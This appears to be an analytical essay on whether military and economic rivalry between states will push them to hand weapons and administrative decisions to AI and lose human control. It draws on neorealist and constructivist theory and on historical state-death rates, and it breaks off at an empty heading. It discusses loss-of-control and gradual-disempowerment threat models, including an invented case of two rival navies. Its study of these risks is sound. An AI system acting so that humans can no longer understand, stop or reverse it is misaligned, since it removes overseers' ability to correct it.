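# Does competition between states force them to hand military and administrative decisions to AI?

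## The argument that competition will remove human control

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect rivalry between states to push people out of military and government decisions. They argue that states compete for security, and that AI will come to do much of the work of soldiers and officials faster and more cheaply than people can. They conclude that a state that insists on human approval will then fall behind a rival that drops it, so states will lose control of their own armies and administrations even if none of them wants to. These ideas about international competition come mainly from neorealism, a theory older than modern AI.

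The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out neorealism in 1979. The theory starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense does not imply disorder. Two neighbours with a quiet border and a century of trade still live in anarchy, because no higher authority would protect either if the other attacked. Neorealists hold that this condition shapes how states behave, whatever their constitutions or the character of their leaders. In their view, each state must provide its own security, so it watches what its rivals can do, and a state that fails to adopt practices that work for others tends to fall behind or, at worst, disappear. Waltz named two pressures on states, which were competition and socialization, the process by which states come to conform to what others treat as normal. The opposite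 of anarchy is hierarchy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the two terms to describe an extreme outcome, in which AI far more capable than people gives one state a decisive advantage over all the others and anarchy ends.

### Delegation and the degrees of human control

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that officials or soldiers used to handle. For example, the AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, provides for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some are meant to help manage battles, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Others are meant to do office work. A separate project gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial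 AI models.

Delegating a decision to AI can leave people with more or less control over it. Military writers describe the degree of control by a person's position relative to the "loop" in which a weapon finds, selects and strikes a target, and the same scale can be applied to administrative decisions.

| What people still do | Weapons | Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A person chooses the target ("in the loop") | AI advises and an official decides |
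| Supervise | The weapon acts, and a person watches and can stop it ("on the loop") | AI decides and an official reviews |
| Neither | The weapon selects and strikes unaided ("out of the loop") | AI decides alone |

The American wording of the military terms comes from a Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a fully autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets" with no further human intervention. Operators of a supervised weapon can monitor its attack and halt it. The term "in the loop" is looser than it sounds, since according to the earlier *Defense Primer* (2020) a person must have selected the target or group of targets, but "fire and forget" weapons, which need no guidance after launch, still count.

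Disability claims at a benefits office illustrate the administrative column. Where AI advises, software recommends a decision on each claim, and an official accepts or rejects the recommendation. Where AI decides with review, the software grants or refuses the claim, and an official reviews appeals and perhaps a sample of the other decisions. Where AI decides alone, the office sends the decision letter without anyone there having read the file.

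American policy leaves all three military degrees open. The US does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does, as the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's latest *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but adds that they are not yet in widespread development. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 revision, the directive calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording leaves much unsettled, and even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

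### Automating a task and losing the power to take it back

None of these arrangements is by itself a loss of control. A warship's captain might set the missile defences to fire on their own during an attack and turn that setting off an hour later. Nobody approves or supervises the shots during that hour, but the captain chose the arrangement, knows roughly what the system will do and can end it. For this argument, human control means the practical ability of responsible people to understand, stop and reverse what a delegated system does. A state can automate a task without losing that ability, and it has lost control only when the ability is gone.

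*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this account, goals have levels, and someone who loses control at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. The captain gives up aiming but still decides whether the ship fights. The paper also describes the inability to re-set goals, a failure in which people have changed their minds about what they want but can no longer change what the system pursues.

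Conversely, a person may sign every decision and control very little. An official who approves four hundred recommendations a day, with no means of checking them, has only nominal control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI decisions in government might become too complex for meaningful human review. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) locates a similar weakness in the companies that supply the models. If a supplier determines which options appear on the commander's screen and which requests the model refuses, the commander is free to choose, but only within limits the supplier has set.

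Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how organisations could gradually lose the ability to take tasks back from AI. Organisations first hand over emails and routine paperwork, then whole projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace, they need more AI to keep up. Staff lose the skills they would need to run things by hand. Eventually, although the systems could still be switched off, doing so would cause prohibitive damage, like shutting off a national power grid. A scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of ways AI might lead to everyone's death, adds a political obstacle. In it, AI controls millions of drones guarding hostile borders, under rules of escalation that leaders have tightened to look tough. Leaders who later want to reverse this face practical difficulties and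 also look weak to their constituents.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument that competition will bring states to this point has five premises.

1. States compete in a way that punishes weakness.
2. Delegation to AI makes states stronger.
3. Keeping humans in control forfeits much of that gain.
4. States that fall behind disappear, or copy the leaders to avoid disappearing.
5. This happens faster than states can decide or agree otherwise.

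The conclusion is that human control goes, whatever states want.

Neorealism starts from the claim that competition punishes weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that where no central authority exists, states must rely on their own strength, because threats may come unexpectedly and help may not come at all. This holds even if no state is greedy. The punishment can range from a poor bargain in a trade dispute to conquest.

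The second premise, that delegation brings strength, rests on military and economic grounds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI systems are faster than human operators, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* gives the example of simulated dogfights in which AI agents flew F-16 fighters through manoeuvres that a human pilot could not physically withstand. On the economic side, Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour. A state with enough advanced chips could then run the equivalent of a large skilled workforce without having the population for one.

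A state might accept all this and still keep people in charge if doing so were only a small disadvantage. The third premise is that the disadvantage is not small, and the usual reason given is speed. Suppose a system identifies a target every two seconds and an officer needs thirty seconds to check one. A single officer can then check only one target in fifteen. Fifteen officers could keep up, but each target would still wait thirty seconds, and that delay may decide the fight against an enemy whose weapons fire immediately. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time as one of the ways control fails. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same claim about business, where they think attempts at oversight only confirm that commerce has moved beyond what people can understand.

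The fourth premise involves two processes, elimination and imitation. In elimination, the population of states changes because some cease to exist while others survive. In imitation, a state adopts a practice because it seems to have worked for another state. Both differ from unequal growth, in which a state loses power because others grow faster but may survive for centuries as a lesser power. The argument holds only if the threat of elimination is serious enough that even states that could survive with less power copy the leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the temptation may be strongest for states already losing power. They write that automated decisions about nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

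The fifth premise is that states cannot agree to stop soon enough, even if they see the danger. They have limited weapons before, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and finds conditions less favourable for AI on all of them. Among the obstacles are that more actors can enter the field, the technology has no good substitutes, and there is too little time to build institutions. The paper considers the decisive obstacle to be that a state cannot stop military AI without also stopping the AI on which its productivity depends. Compliance is also harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish between two missiles that looked identical, only one of which was banned, and did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They know of no comparable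 measurement that would reveal what an AI system will do. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that coordination failures can prevent collective action even when all parties recognise the danger.

### Two rivals on a strait

An invented case shows how the premises fit together. Norland and Estmark face each other across a strait, and each patrols it with armed drones. Both governments know that no court or ally would help Estmark if Norland seized its outlying islands (premise 1). Both use AI to spot and track intruders, and find that they can patrol twice the area with half the crews (premise 2). Estmark's parliament requires an officer to approve every shot. Norland had the same rule but drops it. In the next clash, Norland's drones fire within two seconds while Estmark's wait half a minute for approval, and Estmark loses forty aircraft and an island (premise 3). If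 approval had taken a fraction of a second, Estmark could have kept the rule without losing the island.

Estmark's cabinet can now keep the rule and go on losing islands until it loses its independence, which would leave only a state without human approval on the strait. Or it can copy Norland (premise 4), which it does. Officers move from approving shots to watching a screen with a stop button, and when they prove too slow to follow the fighting, the navy reassigns them. On shore, Norland's supply ministry also lets AI order replacement drones, and Estmark's officials, who used to read each contract before signing it, start signing contracts in batches and later stop signing them.

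Neither government likes this. Diplomats propose a treaty to restore human approval on both sides, but neither side can tell from outside whether the other's drones wait for an officer, and the talks take two years while new software arrives every month (premise 5). By the time a draft exists, the officers who could run the patrols by hand have retired. At about this point Estmark loses the power to take back the task it automated, because a navy that switched its system off would leave the strait unguarded until it had trained new officers.

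### Who makes the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains one of the fullest recent versions of this argument. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so governments will in effect have to rely on automated defence. They expect control to pass to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, rather than through a coup by machines.

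Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that military leaders who compare human-run with AI-run capabilities "will inevitably conclude" that the AI should replace the operators, and that refusing to adopt the better system may look irresponsible. They also argue that as AI takes over more, operations become so opaque and complex that meaningful oversight is impractical.

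Both papers present this as a warning and propose remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI weapons, carefully bring AI into military command, and deter the most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz want arms control, and suggest that each state might insist its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. So neither paper accepts the strict form of the fifth premise, that no decision or agreement could come in time.

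Some of the same reasoning appears in official policy. In the January 2026 memorandum setting out the Department of War's strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". In his view, moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than using AI with "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. Hegseth asks for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of public release, and the memorandum creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The published text contains no order to drop human approval of strikes.

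## What Waltz meant by competition and socialization

The fourth premise, that states which fall behind disappear or copy the leaders, goes back to a few pages of Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz used two mechanisms, socialization and competition, to explain how anarchy could affect what states do. He illustrated both with everyday examples before applying them to states.

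Socialization happens in any group whose members deal with one another regularly. Members praise those who behave as the group expects and ridicule those who do not. Some nonconformists change their behavior and others leave, so the remaining members behave more alike than their characters would suggest, although nobody drew up any rules.

Competition also makes behaviour more alike, but through results rather than opinion. Waltz imagined someone planning to open a shoe store, who notices that shoe stores tend to cluster. Stores in good places make money and stores in bad places close, whether the owner surveyed the market or picked a street because it was near her mother's house. Waltz therefore thought the clustering didn't justify concluding that the town regulates where stores go, or that the owners have studied the economics of location. He argued that where results decide who stays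 in business, an observer can predict the pattern without knowing anyone's intentions.

This is why the mechanism appeals to writers who worry about AI. If it works among states as it does among shoe stores, humans could lose control even though no government meant to give it up.

### The Prussian staff and Soviet diplomacy

Waltz's main example of competition among states is the Prussian general staff, the corps of officers who planned Prussia's campaigns. According to *The Case of the Prussian General Staff*, the Prussians concluded from Napoleon's failure that nobody could lead the new mass armies in the traditional way. Helmuth von Moltke, who took charge of the staff in 1857, built a system of highly trained, interchangeable officers who had studied at a war academy, so the army did not depend on one commander's genius. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and, with its German allies, defeated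 the larger and richer France in the war that began in 1870. Waltz wrote that the major continental powers and Japan quickly imitated the Prussian staff.

Britain and the United States did not copy Prussia, and Waltz inferred that they were outside the immediate arena of competition. That is plausible, since the sea protected both from large armies. But if copying Prussia confirms the theory, and not copying it only shows that a state was not competing hard enough, then no case can count against the theory. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to measure each state's exposure first, perhaps by the size of the armies on its borders, and only then look at who copied. Both countries did create general staffs in the first decade of the twentieth century, some thirty years after the French defeat and soon after badly organised wars, Britain's in South Africa and the United States'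 in Cuba.

Waltz illustrated socialization with a hard case, Soviet Russia, which conformed to common practice although it would have preferred not to. The Bolsheviks began by preaching world revolution and flouting diplomatic convention. Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue a few proclamations and then close the ministry. But in 1922 they sent Georgy Chicherin, a conventionally dressed and well-mannered diplomat, to an international conference at Genoa, and Lenin told him to avoid big words. Chicherin secured a treaty with Germany, the other outcast of the period.

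Waltz presented the Bolsheviks' turn to traditional diplomacy as socialization, but it is not a clear example, because he explained it by competition. He argued that a state in a competitive arena may need help from others, and that refusing to play the game could lead to its destruction. Nothing in the episode suggests that the Bolsheviks had come to regard traditional diplomacy as proper; they changed their behavior because it benefited them.

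### Dying out and learning

Waltz's account of competition is ambiguous because he used one word, "selection", for two different outcomes. When some firms do better than the rest, he wrote, the others either "emulate them or they fall by the wayside". A town's shoe stores become more clustered whether a seller on a quiet street moves to the busy one or goes bankrupt. Someone who looks only at the map cannot tell which happened, and for an economist the difference may not matter much.

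How practices spread among states affects how quickly states can change. If practices spread because the states without them die, change can go no faster than states die. If states learn practices from each other, change can go as fast as news travels and governments reorganise, but copying is then a government's decision, and it might decide not to.

Constructivists such as Alexander Wendt hold that shared ideas shape what states want as well as how they pursue it. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt found Waltz's account of process underdeveloped and replaced it with a distinction between natural and cultural selection, taken from the study of human evolution. In natural selection, organisms poorly adapted to their environment fail to reproduce, and better adapted ones replace them. A trait spreads only because its carriers reproduce more, so nobody has to notice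 or understand it. In cultural selection, people pass on ways of behaving through imitation and learning, which require them to notice, think and intend.

Natural selection takes many generations to change a population, but Wendt argues that imitation can do it within one, as soon as someone shows that an idea works. He adds that imitation slows once a population has absorbed a set of ideas, because new ideas must then overcome entrenched ones, but he expects it to remain faster than natural selection.

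Wendt also doubts that natural selection has much effect on modern states. Following the political scientist Timothy McKeown, he reasons that selection works only where survival is difficult, and modern states survive fairly easily. He calls the result "slack", or low selection pressure. Selection pressure is the degree to which a practice changes a state's chance of surviving or growing relative to others. Where it is low, inefficient states survive. Waltz himself remarked that states rarely die, which fits badly with a mechanism he had illustrated with bankruptcies.

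Imitation also depends on what people count as success. Wendt distinguishes material success, which means gaining power or wealth, from status success, which means gaining prestige. Even what counts as material success varies with the culture. Conquest, for example, once brought a ruler glory but today makes a state a pariah. He cites the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues, who documented that states' forms of organisation rapidly became more alike in the late twentieth century without any material incentive linked to survival.

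Wendt also describes social learning, in which states learn who they are from how others treat them. He imagines two strangers. If one treats the other as an object to use, the other concludes that it has no rights in the relationship and becomes selfish too. After enough rounds, both see each other as enemies, though this wasn't inevitable. On this view, a government that announces a race in military AI may help create it, because its rivals respond to the announcement as well as to the weapons.

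### Five processes

These distinctions give five ways a practice, such as letting weapons fire without human approval, could become common: elimination, unequal growth, imitation, socialization and deliberate choice. In deliberate choice, a government adopts or rejects a practice based on its own judgement of the merits, either alone or by agreement with others.

| Process | What changes | What an observer would see |
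|---|---|---|
| Elimination | States without the practice cease to exist | Fewer states, and survivors that had the practice all along |
| Unequal growth | States with the practice gain wealth and arms faster | The same states with the same practices, but different shares of power |
| Imitation | A state changes its practice after another succeeds with it | Adoption that follows a visible success and starts among the winner's rivals |
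| Socialization | A state changes to match what others treat as normal | Adoption even by states with no rival to fear, often in form more than substance |
| Deliberate choice | A government judges the practice for itself | Similar states that choose differently, and policies that change with governments or treaties |

Elimination, imitation and unequal growth can each produce the same rise in the share of military power held by states that let weapons fire without approval. Suppose there are 100 equally strong states and 20 of them allow this, so those 20 hold a fifth of the world's military power. Some time later, such states hold two-fifths. Elimination could have caused the rise if 50 of the other 80 states had vanished and nobody had absorbed their strength, leaving 20 out of 50. Imitation could have caused it if 20 more states had changed their rules, making 40 out of 100. Unequal growth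 could have caused it without any state vanishing or changing its rules, but this would take about fifty years if the original 20 built up their forces two percentage points a year faster than the rest.

A list of states and their military budgets is enough to tell those three apart. Imitation, socialization and deliberate choice are harder to separate, because in all of them a surviving government changes its own rules. They differ in the government's reasons, and dates and documents are the evidence for those reasons. Imitators act after another state succeeds, and they discuss that success in their staff papers. A state under social pressure may copy the visible parts of a practice and leave out the parts that make it work. For example, the US Army wore Prussian-style spiked helmets on parade by the early 1880s, two decades before it had a general staff. The test for deliberate choice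 is whether the government would have decided the same way if no other state had tried the practice.

Several processes often act together. Prussia's officers deliberately chose its reform after thinking about Napoleon, and other states across the continent then imitated it. Hendrik Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states displaced rivals such as city-states and leagues of towns through both competitive advantage and recognition by other actors. The advantage came from standard weights and measures and other economic reforms, and from the greater capacity to wage war that went with them.

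In the example of the two rivals on a strait, Estmark imitates its rival and drops human approval because it fears elimination. Wendt describes the same combination of imitation and fear when he writes that states not yet in danger of extinction might decide to fight fire with fire. A threat can change behaviour without being carried out, so a low rate of state death does not refute the argument about AI. It does make the argument depend more on what governments believe. A cabinet may overrate the danger and give up control it could safely have kept, or underrate it and keep a rule that is making it lose the war.

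### What the theory leaves open

Waltz predicted that competitors would tend to become alike, but he did not specify which practices states will copy, how quickly, or how closely. He did say that how quickly a nonconforming state changes depends on how involved it is in the system, and that a ruler can hold on to revolutionary ideas only in a country that competition barely touches. Milner and Solstad add in *Technological Change and the International System* that the pressure also varies over time.

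States have difficulty knowing what to copy from a victor. In 1866 Prussian infantry had a rifle that they could reload lying down, and in 1870 Prussia had better artillery than France. It also used railways to assemble its armies quickly. Foreign officers had to guess what had caused the victories, and many settled on Prussia's general staff. Governments watching a future war between partly automated armies would face the same problem. If the side with less human control won, it might have won because it had stopped requiring human approval, or because it had more drones.

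John Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, explains why Waltz's theory is so loose. Mearsheimer, also a realist, assumes in his own theory that states usually act rationally, but Waltz refused to make that assumption. In Waltz's theory, states often act foolishly, and the system tends to punish them for it. Waltz therefore accepted that he could not explain what a particular state does, which would take a separate theory of foreign policy that dealt mostly with domestic politics. Waltz meant his theory to explain international outcomes, such as the alliances that repeatedly form against a state that grows too strong.

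Mearsheimer doubts that a theory can reliably predict outcomes if it cannot predict how the great powers behave, because outcomes depend largely on what they do. A defender of Waltz could answer that the pattern among shoe stores is predictable even though no single owner's behaviour is. But that answer relies on there being many stores that often fail. A town may have dozens, and bad ones close every year. There are only a few great powers, they seldom cease to exist, and one unusual decision in Washington or Beijing could change the whole pattern.

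A government's decision to stop requiring human approval for strikes is a policy, and Waltz said he could not predict policies. If human control disappeared generally, that would be an outcome of the kind he hoped to explain. But competition, as he described it, favours whatever works, and he never claimed that the most automated force works best. Competition would also put an army at a disadvantage if its AI shot down its own aircraft, or a government if its software paid the wrong people. If armies with officers in charge won more often, the same theory would predict that human control would spread.

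Waltz's theory cannot by itself predict the end of human control. It supports the claim that if states are close rivals, they will tend, over some unstated period, to resemble whichever of them does best. To conclude that they will lose human control, one must also show that removing people brings a large advantage and that rivals can see where the advantage came from. Waltz gave no timetable, so his theory does not support the fifth premise, that all this happens too fast for governments to agree otherwise. Evidence against the claim about resemblance would be a group of close rivals that kept very different degrees of human control for decades, even though the state with the least human control clearly did better.

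### Technology at large and small scales

Waltz wrote about states and mentioned technology mainly as something they copy. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI at Google DeepMind, made technology the subject in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops with some independence from people's wishes and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's work. They usually explain technologies instead by the choices, interests and conflicts of the people who make and use them.

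Dafoe thinks each view can be right under different conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. People's choices are easy to see in one factory or one decade, but over centuries and continents they matter less and the direction looks more fixed.

To explain this, Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition constrain the joint evolution of technology and society to certain paths. The reasoning resembles Waltz's. People in many places combine tools and institutions in many ways, and some combinations bring more wealth or military power than others. Groups that use the stronger combinations grow, conquer their neighbours or are imitated. Fewer combinations therefore remain common, even though each group may have been free to choose differently. Dafoe treats this mechanism as a special case of a broader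 theory, sociotechnical selectionism, whose special cases also include accounts that stress human choice. He returned to the subject in a 2024 article with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel on how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states.

Japan's history shows why the scale of analysis matters. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country at peace and restricted foreign contact, Japanese gunnery fell far behind Europe's for some two hundred years. A historian of Japan in 1750 would be right to explain this by domestic politics. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan had begun to conscript a modern army on European lines. Seen across the whole world from 1500 to 1900, the Japanese exception looks like a delay, although people in Japan could live their whole lives within it.

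Dafoe's condition weakens the argument about AI in one respect. His mechanism is most reliable for broad trends over long periods, such as armies making heavy use of computing. Choices matter more in smaller-scale questions, such as whether a particular navy keeps requiring an officer's approval to fire over the next ten years. For the argument to hold, the loss of human control would have to be either a very broad trend or the result of much faster competition than in the past. If it came slowly, governments would have the time that, according to the fifth premise, they lack.

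### Whether Darwinian language helps

All these accounts borrow from evolutionary biology. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, Samuel Bagg doubts that the borrowing achieves much. He does not deny that natural selection applies to societies, and for the sake of argument he grants the strongest version of the claim, that every social practice of interest exists because it was adaptive, meaning that its effects helped it spread. Even then, he argues, social scientists would have little reason to change how they work.

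He gives several reasons. A biologist can usually explain an animal's trait by a few pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. A social practice may spread because it wins wars, makes money, attracts migrants or looks prestigious, and these pressures often conflict. Biologists can often separate causes with controlled experiments, which students of society mostly cannot run. And when an adaptive explanation of a social practice has good evidence, it tends to be something people already knew. For example, people already knew that horsemanship helped the Mongols conquer much of Asia, so calling it an adaptation adds nothing.

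The same complaint applies to the claim that delegation to AI is adaptive. If the claim means that armies which delegate win more battles, it can be tested by studying battles. But it explains nothing if it means only that delegation is spreading, because the spread is what needs explaining.

Part of the reply comes from Bagg's own conclusion. He allows that Darwinian thinking is useful for explaining practices that are harmful but adaptive, and his example is the spread of advanced weapons and hierarchical states. Any one society could decline them, as Ming China may have done when it abandoned its great sea voyages in the early fifteenth century. But as long as they helped societies wage war, somebody would eventually use them that way, and they would spread by conquest or by what Bagg calls "defensive imitation". This reasoning is needed to judge whether restraint by some states can last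 while others remain free to try the alternative, which is the question about human control. A historian can do without it when explaining why a particular king bought cannon.

Bagg points out that an adaptive practice need only promote its own spread. It can therefore survive competition without being good for anybody, though people tend to assume otherwise. For example, every state on a contested border might adopt automatic fire, and all of them might end up less safe than before.

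Bagg also concludes that changing the conditions that make a harmful practice advantageous can prevent it, but persuading governments one by one to give it up will not, because some government will hold out. On the strait, a promise from Norland's cabinet to restore human approval would last only until the next cabinet or the next rival saw an advantage in breaking it. Making human approval faster would remove that advantage.

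## How often states die, and how fast elimination works

Waltz didn't say how quickly elimination works, but records of past state deaths are good enough to estimate it. In its strict form, the fourth premise is that states which keep people in control will cease to exist. For that to happen within a few decades, states would have to die often. They would also have to die because they were militarily weak, since otherwise a stronger army would not save them.

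### State deaths since 1816

Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist who has studied state death for more than twenty years, defines it in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Poland died in this sense in 1795, when Austria, Prussia and Russia took the last of its territory. A revolution is not a state death, because the new government still conducts the country's foreign policy.

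Fazal counts about one state death every three years from 1816 to 1945, when the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. Fazal also notes in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used a statistical method called event history analysis to find out which states were most at risk of dying. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate, for example, how smoking changes a patient's chance of dying in a given year. Fazal focused mainly on buffer states, which lie between two rivals, and controlled for power, alliances and the changes that followed the Second World War.

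She found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states. She argues that each rival fears the other will seize the country between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Even a rival that would prefer the country to stay independent therefore has a reason to seize it first. Korea was in this position between China, Russia and Japan, and Japan annexed it in 1910.

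Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, with exceptions such as North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975. Fazal also counts some occupations as violent deaths even where the borders stayed the same, including those after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. More often, a strong state replaced a weaker state's government but let the state survive, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956.

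About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later regained their independence, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of which ones would. Poland regained its independence in 1918, after more than a century without it.

### Why it matters that power hardly predicts survival

The 2004 analysis also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This is a bigger problem for the argument about AI than the small number of deaths, because elimination spreads a practice only if states without it die more often than states with it. If power does little to keep a state alive, delegation to AI might double a state's military power and still not spread through elimination.

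Fazal's work suggests that location and diplomatic standing mattered a good deal to a state's survival. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only trade agreements with the colonial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states where those powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Punjab but never opened a diplomatic mission there. Punjab had one of the most modern armies in Asia, trained with help from veterans of Napoleon's wars, but Britain still annexed the state in 1849.

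Power could still strongly affect a state's survival in some circumstances, even if the relationship is weak on average. Powerful states tend to fight more wars, which may cancel out their better chance of surviving each one, and weak states often survive by finding a protector. AI might also create larger gaps in power than any in Fazal's data. So the finding does not rule out elimination by AI-run armies, but anyone who predicts it needs to explain why power would protect states better in future than it did in the past.

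### How long elimination would take

A short calculation shows how fast elimination could work. Call the states that give up human control adopters and the states that keep it laggards. Suppose that adopters die at a yearly rate *m* and laggards at a higher rate, *m* + *d*. After *t* years, the number of adopters has shrunk by a factor of e^(−*mt*) and the number of laggards by a factor of e^(−(*m*+*d*)*t*), where e is the constant 2.718. Dividing the first by the second removes *m*:

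adopters ÷ laggards after *t* years = (adopters ÷ laggards at the start) × e^(*dt*)

The speed therefore depends only on *d*, the difference between the two death rates. If adopters and laggards died equally often, the world would never move towards either practice, even if every state were in great danger.

Fazal's figures give a value for *d*. A third of today's roughly 195 states is about 65, and one death every three years among 65 states is a yearly rate of one in 195, or about 0.5%. The assumption most favorable to elimination is that adopters never die and laggards die at this rate. For adopters to go from 10% of states to 90%, the ratio of adopters to laggards has to rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. The factor e^(*dt*) reaches 81 when *dt* is about 4.39, which takes about 860 years at a rate of one in 195.

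A smaller difference makes the process even slower. If laggards died at 0.6% a year and adopters at 0.4%, the same change would take about 2,200 years. For the change to happen within 20 years, about one laggard in five would have to die every year, which in today's world is about 35 states in the first year.

These figures assume that every laggard faces the same constant risk of dying, that no state changes its practice, and that new states split between the two practices in the same proportions as existing ones. They also count every state death, including peaceful mergers unrelated to military weakness. If half the dead laggards were restored with their old practices, elimination would take roughly twice the 860 years.

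Elimination would be much faster if a laggard died every three years however few were left, so that the risk to each remaining laggard kept rising. Adopters would then make up 90% of surviving states in about 170 years, but only because all but about seven of the original 65 states had died.

Counting more states also shortens the estimate somewhat. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths compiled a register of sovereign states that includes many the usual lists leave out, especially outside Europe. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) introduces its second version, which identifies 482 states between 1816 and 2016, up from 363 in the first. Fewer than 200 states exist today, so at least 280 of the 482 must have ended. If about 150 existed in a typical year, which is only a guess, about 0.9% of states died each year on average, and the change would take around 470 years.

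An average over a century can hide short bursts, and at least one burst eliminated states fast enough to drive a change within 20 years. Between March 1938 and the spring of 1941, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union annexed or occupied about half the states of Europe, or roughly one in five each year. But most of these states were independent again within a few years, although the Baltic states did not regain independence until 1991. Germany, which had conquered most of them, was under foreign occupation by the summer of 1945. The conquests did not make the German way of running a state universal in Europe, though an observer in 1941 might reasonably have expected them to.

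### When a few great powers hold most of the power

The calculation counts Luxembourg and China as one state each. That is misleading if the question is who controls most of the world's military force, because the death of one great power would matter more than the deaths of fifty small states.

Great powers have not died often either. Since 1816 there have usually been between five and eight. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, Germany defeated France and occupied much of it in 1940, the Allies occupied Germany and Japan in 1945, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. That is five deaths, or about one every forty years, even counting Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union, which broke up without a foreign army taking the capital. If only one of six equally strong great powers had given up human control, all five others would have to die before adopters held 90% of the power, even if the adopter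 absorbed the strength of each rival that died. At one death every forty years, this would take two centuries.

However, an average means little for so few states. Three of the five deaths came within about five years, in a single war, so another war between great powers could change the balance almost at once. Its outcome would also depend heavily on luck. Suppose two great powers fight to the finish, and giving up human control raises a state's chance of winning to 60%. Over hundreds of wars among hundreds of states, those that gave up control would eventually prevail, but in a single war the side that kept people in control would still win 40% of the time.

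If the more automated state won, it would no longer have a rival of its own size, and it would lose most of its competitive reason for keeping people out of its decisions. Nuclear weapons also make such a war less likely to end in conquest. No state has ever conquered a nuclear-armed one, and unless AI gave the attacker a decisive advantage, trying would risk the attacker's own destruction.

### Clans in New Guinea

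For comparison, groups in highland New Guinea fought much more often. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records to estimate how often these groups died out. They wanted to know whether competition between groups could spread customs that helped the whole group, a process called cultural group selection.

In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the historical modeller Peter Turchin cites an estimate that 35% of men among the Mae Enga, a people of the New Guinea highlands, died from war-related causes. He reports that 18% of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples in the study, this extinction rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives a lower overall rate from the same research, 10% every 25 years.

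Elimination was slow even where a third of men died in war. The median rate was about 0.7% of clans a year, not much higher than the rate for states between 1816 and 1945. At that rate, if only clans without a certain custom died out, the custom would take about 600 years to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

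Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain that when defeat made a clan extinct, most of its members survived, fled and joined other clans. They add that the New Guinea cases contain little information about which customs the fighting might have favoured, so the study can show only how fast selection could have worked.

Turchin notes that larger groups were much safer than clans. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that whole language groups rarely destroyed one another. He attributes their survival to the mountains and forests, which kept wars small and local. Modern states are far larger than these language groups, so the clan figures probably overstate how quickly elimination could work among them.

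### Whether survival is hard enough for selection to work

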